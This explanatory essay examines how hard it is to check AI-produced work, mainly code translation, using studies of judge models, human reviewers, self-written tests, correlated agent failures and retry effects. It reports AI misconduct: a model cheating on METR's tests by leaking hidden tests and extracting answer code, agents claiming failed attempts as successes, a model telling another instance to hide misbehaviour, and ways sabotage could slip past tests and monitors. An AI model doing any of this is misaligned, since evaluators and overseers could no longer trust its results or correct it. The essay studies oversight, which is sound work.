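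Giving the judge the correct answer may help more than asking it to reason harder. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested a model that graded answers about solar-cell data, some of which came from SQL queries. The model accepted 46.6% of the wrong SQL-based answers when it had only the question and the answer, 26.0% when it was given the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it was given the correct answer. In translation, running the original program usually supplies the correct answer, so ordinary software can do most of the comparison.

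A model can still help by suggesting inputs to test. When Sun and colleagues studied 72 apparent mistakes by o4-mini, 17 were faults in their own data. In four of these, the model had correctly identified an input on which two programs behaved differently, although both had passed every test in the contest. A tester can confirm such an answer by running both programs on that input, but can't confirm a bare claim of equivalence this way.

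## What does this show about overseeing AI?

Anyone who relies on AI work has to decide whether to accept it, usually without redoing it. Silent errors make that decision hard because nothing in the output points to them. The evidence on translation suggests a broader argument about overseeing AI:

1. Translation is a favourable case for oversight, because testers can run the original to get the right output.
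2. Translation systems' own checks accepted defective translations even so.
3. Many other tasks have no such oracle.
4. Oversight of those tasks should therefore be harder, other things being equal.

### Is translation a favourable case?

A translation is easier to check than a research plan in one respect, because testers can run the original and compare the results. The original may be unavailable to them, however, as with programs that run only on a mainframe. A translated program also has to match the original on every permitted input, whereas a report with a clumsy paragraph is still useful, so the number of defective translations may partly reflect this stricter standard.

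Mathematics can be an even better case, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) contrasts an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs others could check, with reports that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked other organisations during testing. Taylor, who heads an AI company, argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly but the capacity to check them is not. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure this gap.

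### Were the failed checks careless?

A sceptic could say that the second premise shows only bad engineering. Hassnain found that checks worked where they compared complete outputs. Of the 86 defective translations that passed their own system's check, 48 came from Vert, so fixing that one check might have caught more than half of them.

But carelessness doesn't explain most of the other 38. ACTOR accounts for 26 of them, and its check properly compared outputs on held-out inputs. The hard part is choosing inputs that reveal the defects. Across the systems whose test inputs are known, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations appear only on inputs that the check never ran.

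A bank replacing its payment software has more to lose than the developers of a research prototype, so it may test more thoroughly. The second premise is therefore better evidence about published success rates than about careful migrations.

### Where there is no oracle

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

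METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

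These results measure how well AI does the work, not how well people can check it. The experts had no oracle but still recognised that the papers and test designs were poor, so oversight succeeded. The argument's conclusion matters more once AI work is good enough that its faults are no longer obvious. Reviewers would then depend on careful reading or on a second AI system, and experiments have studied both.

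### What human reviewers catch

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the result. Older OpenAI models had written the assertions. Each participant judged ten examples, and about two thirds of the participants were professional developers.

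The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they correctly rejected one. More experienced programmers did no better.

One function returns the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With shorter variable names, the incorrect assertion is:

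```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1
                      if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

The last condition, which seems to remove repeats, counts values in the result, `ret`, instead of in the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two, so it fails. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion identified it as wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function.

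Suppose a reviewer with the overall success rates checks 100 items, 10 of which are wrong. The reviewer would accept about 67 correct items and five wrong ones, so the share of errors would fall only from 10% of all items to 7% of accepted ones. The reviewer would also send back more than 20 correct items for unnecessary changes.

Explanations written by a model didn't help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people did worse than with an exact explanation and were more confident than with no explanation. In a follow-up with ten developers who thought aloud, those who decided an assertion was wrong usually worked through an example on which it failed. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong. This suggests giving reviewers of a translation some inputs and both programs' outputs, as well as the code and a summary.

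Assertions differ from translations, and a reviewer who can run the original has an advantage these programmers lacked. But people also misjudge whole programs they have worked on themselves. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people built a small Python function with ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. Everyone wrote at least five tests, confirmed that the code passed them, and predicted how it would do on 33 hidden tests.

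| Preparation before coding | Hidden tests failed, on average | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None required | 21.5 of 33 | 23 points too high |
| Short template | 19.7 of 33 | 6 points too high |
| Detailed template, including edge cases, ties and forbidden behaviour | 11.4 of 33 | 22 points too low |

The detailed template nearly halved the failures and made people more cautious, but their predictions were about as inaccurate as before. Erring toward caution is usually safer because it leads to more checking. Some hidden tests covered plausible rules that the task description didn't state, so the incomplete specification caused part of the failure.

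A model's confidence is also a weak guide to whether its code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that four open-source models often assigned similar probabilities to the text of wrong and correct programs. Tchourakov and colleagues reported that when coding agents fail, they nearly always count the attempt as a success.

### When code and tests share a mistake

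Developers often ask the model that wrote a program to write its tests too. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, most of them small, and had the models write tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same session, after the faulty code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new session, where it saw only the task description.

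Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, but the difference between them is still informative. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor including the task description with the code removed it. The tests ran nearly every line of code in both cases, so a developer who looked only at coverage wouldn't have noticed a problem.

Tests written from the description alone caught more faults, even though in many cases they reached the faulty behaviour less often. They probably caught more because their expected answers were more often right. A model that has just written a wrong formula may use the same formula to work out the test's expected answer. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

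This is good evidence for the first premise. In translation, the expected answer comes from the original, so the model can't corrupt it. But the model can still choose poor test inputs. If its translation of a query doesn't account for NULL, its test data may not include NULL either.

Using a different model as the reviewer gives some independence. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted bugs of well-known kinds, such as an error in the rule for leap years. On bugs that require knowledge of a particular business, AI reviewers from several companies had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Each experiment used only five functions, but the results suggest that a second model may have the same gaps in knowledge as the first.

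A larger experiment measured how often different agents fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a missile-defence program from a specification that researchers had used in 1986. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed 200 starting tests then ran on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two versions failed. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

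Many of the shared failures came from the step where the program decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Several versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough. If the limit is 6, these versions wrongly report that the points don't fit. The same mistake appeared in different languages and in code from different companies' models.

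Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average for a single version would have been 173.

### Passing the test instead of doing the task

An imperfect check becomes less useful when a system keeps trying until it passes. Suppose a check accepts every correct translation and 20% of wrong ones, and each new attempt has the same chance of being right. For 100 tasks, the expected results are:

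| Chance that an attempt is right | One attempt: wrong but accepted | One attempt: rejected | Retry until accepted: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 17 |
| 10% | 18 | 72 | 64 |

On hard tasks, retrying turns most visible failures into silent ones, even if the model isn't targeting the check's weaknesses. A model that learns from each rejection might find those weaknesses faster, although useful feedback can also make later attempts more accurate.

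Models sometimes exploit a test's weaknesses. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

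The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, but it can do so only when it detects the cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

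The US standards agency, NIST, advises that scoring should capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming. For translation, that means comparing behaviour on held-out inputs and, as Vals AI does, confirming that the new program isn't just running the old one. Without an oracle, an evaluator may have to use human approval as the score, and a system could then improve its score by making its work more persuasive but no more accurate.

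### When the volume grows

Better models can leave more undetected errors if people use them for more work. If N is the number of queries, e the share that are wrong and c the share of errors that the check catches, the number of errors left is N × e × (1 − c). Here is an example in which the check catches 80%:

| | Earlier system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Queries translated | 10,000 | 100,000 |
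| Wrong | 300 (3%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Caught | 240 | 800 |
| Left | 60 | 200 |
| Left, as a share of all queries | 0.6% | 0.2% |

To keep the total at 60, the check would have to catch 94% of the errors. Whether the total is the right measure depends on how many of the reports a person is concerned with. Someone who uses one report is safer with the better system, but the person responsible for all of them has more errors to find, though they may also get ten times as much useful work done.

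The example assumes the check remains equally effective. If better models mainly stop making the easy mistakes, the check may catch a smaller share of the rest. If it caught 50% of them, 500 errors would remain.

Human review would be slow at this volume. Kaufman and Murali's participants spent an average of just over two minutes on each example. At that rate, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read 100,000 queries. Reading a random sample is quicker, but if 0.2% of queries are wrong, the sample needs about 1,500 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, and the reviewer could still miss it.

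### Compared with people

People make silent errors too, so a fair comparison would count those in migrations done by hand. There seems to be no published count. A direct test would be to give the same programs to people and AI systems, then run both sets of translations on the same held-out inputs.

The closest evidence is the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the missile-defence program without talking to one another. These programs also failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The reference queries people wrote for text-to-SQL benchmarks contain many mistakes too.

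If people got 5% of 10,000 queries wrong and the same check caught 80% of their errors, 100 errors would remain, compared with 60 for the earlier AI system in the example. AI would then be the better choice despite the imperfect check. The oversight argument is about how hard errors are to detect, so it isn't by itself a reason to avoid using AI.

A single model may repeat the same mistake across thousands of queries, while a team of people may make a wider variety of mistakes. Repetition increases the damage but can make the repair easier, as with rule-based translators.

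### Accident and intent

The translation errors Hassnain traced, such as a function that ignores one of its arguments, look like accidents. Deliberate sabotage would require a system to choose an error because it would cause harm or escape detection. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is closer to intentional than ordinary drift is, but METR describes attempts to get a better score, not to plant a harmful error in someone's software.

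A check that never compares the original program with its translation will miss deliberate errors as easily as accidental ones, and a reviewer who accepts code because it looks plausible will also accept sabotage that looks plausible.

Estimates from random tests and planted bugs are less reliable for deliberate sabotage than for accidental errors. Accidental errors tend to occur in places that testers can guess, such as range limits, NULLs and ties, but a saboteur can avoid these. Suppose a translated payment program works correctly except for one ten-digit account number. A test of a million random account numbers would miss the error 99.99% of the time. A check that catches 99% of random one-line changes might catch none of the changes a capable model designed to evade it.

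Proofs work better against sabotage, because a solver that follows every path through the program would find the special account number as easily as an accidental error at a tax bracket limit. But a saboteur could still hide harmful behaviour in a case the proof excludes, such as failed kernel calls in Heimdall.

Independent checking also matters more if a model might introduce errors deliberately. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A second copy of the same model may therefore be a poor reviewer, because it could help hide errors as well as make the same mistakes.

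Fewer failures on a sound test are good news if the errors are accidental, but if a model makes them deliberately, the drop could mean that it has learned to avoid detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, because those models might have learned to evade monitoring. According to METR, an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
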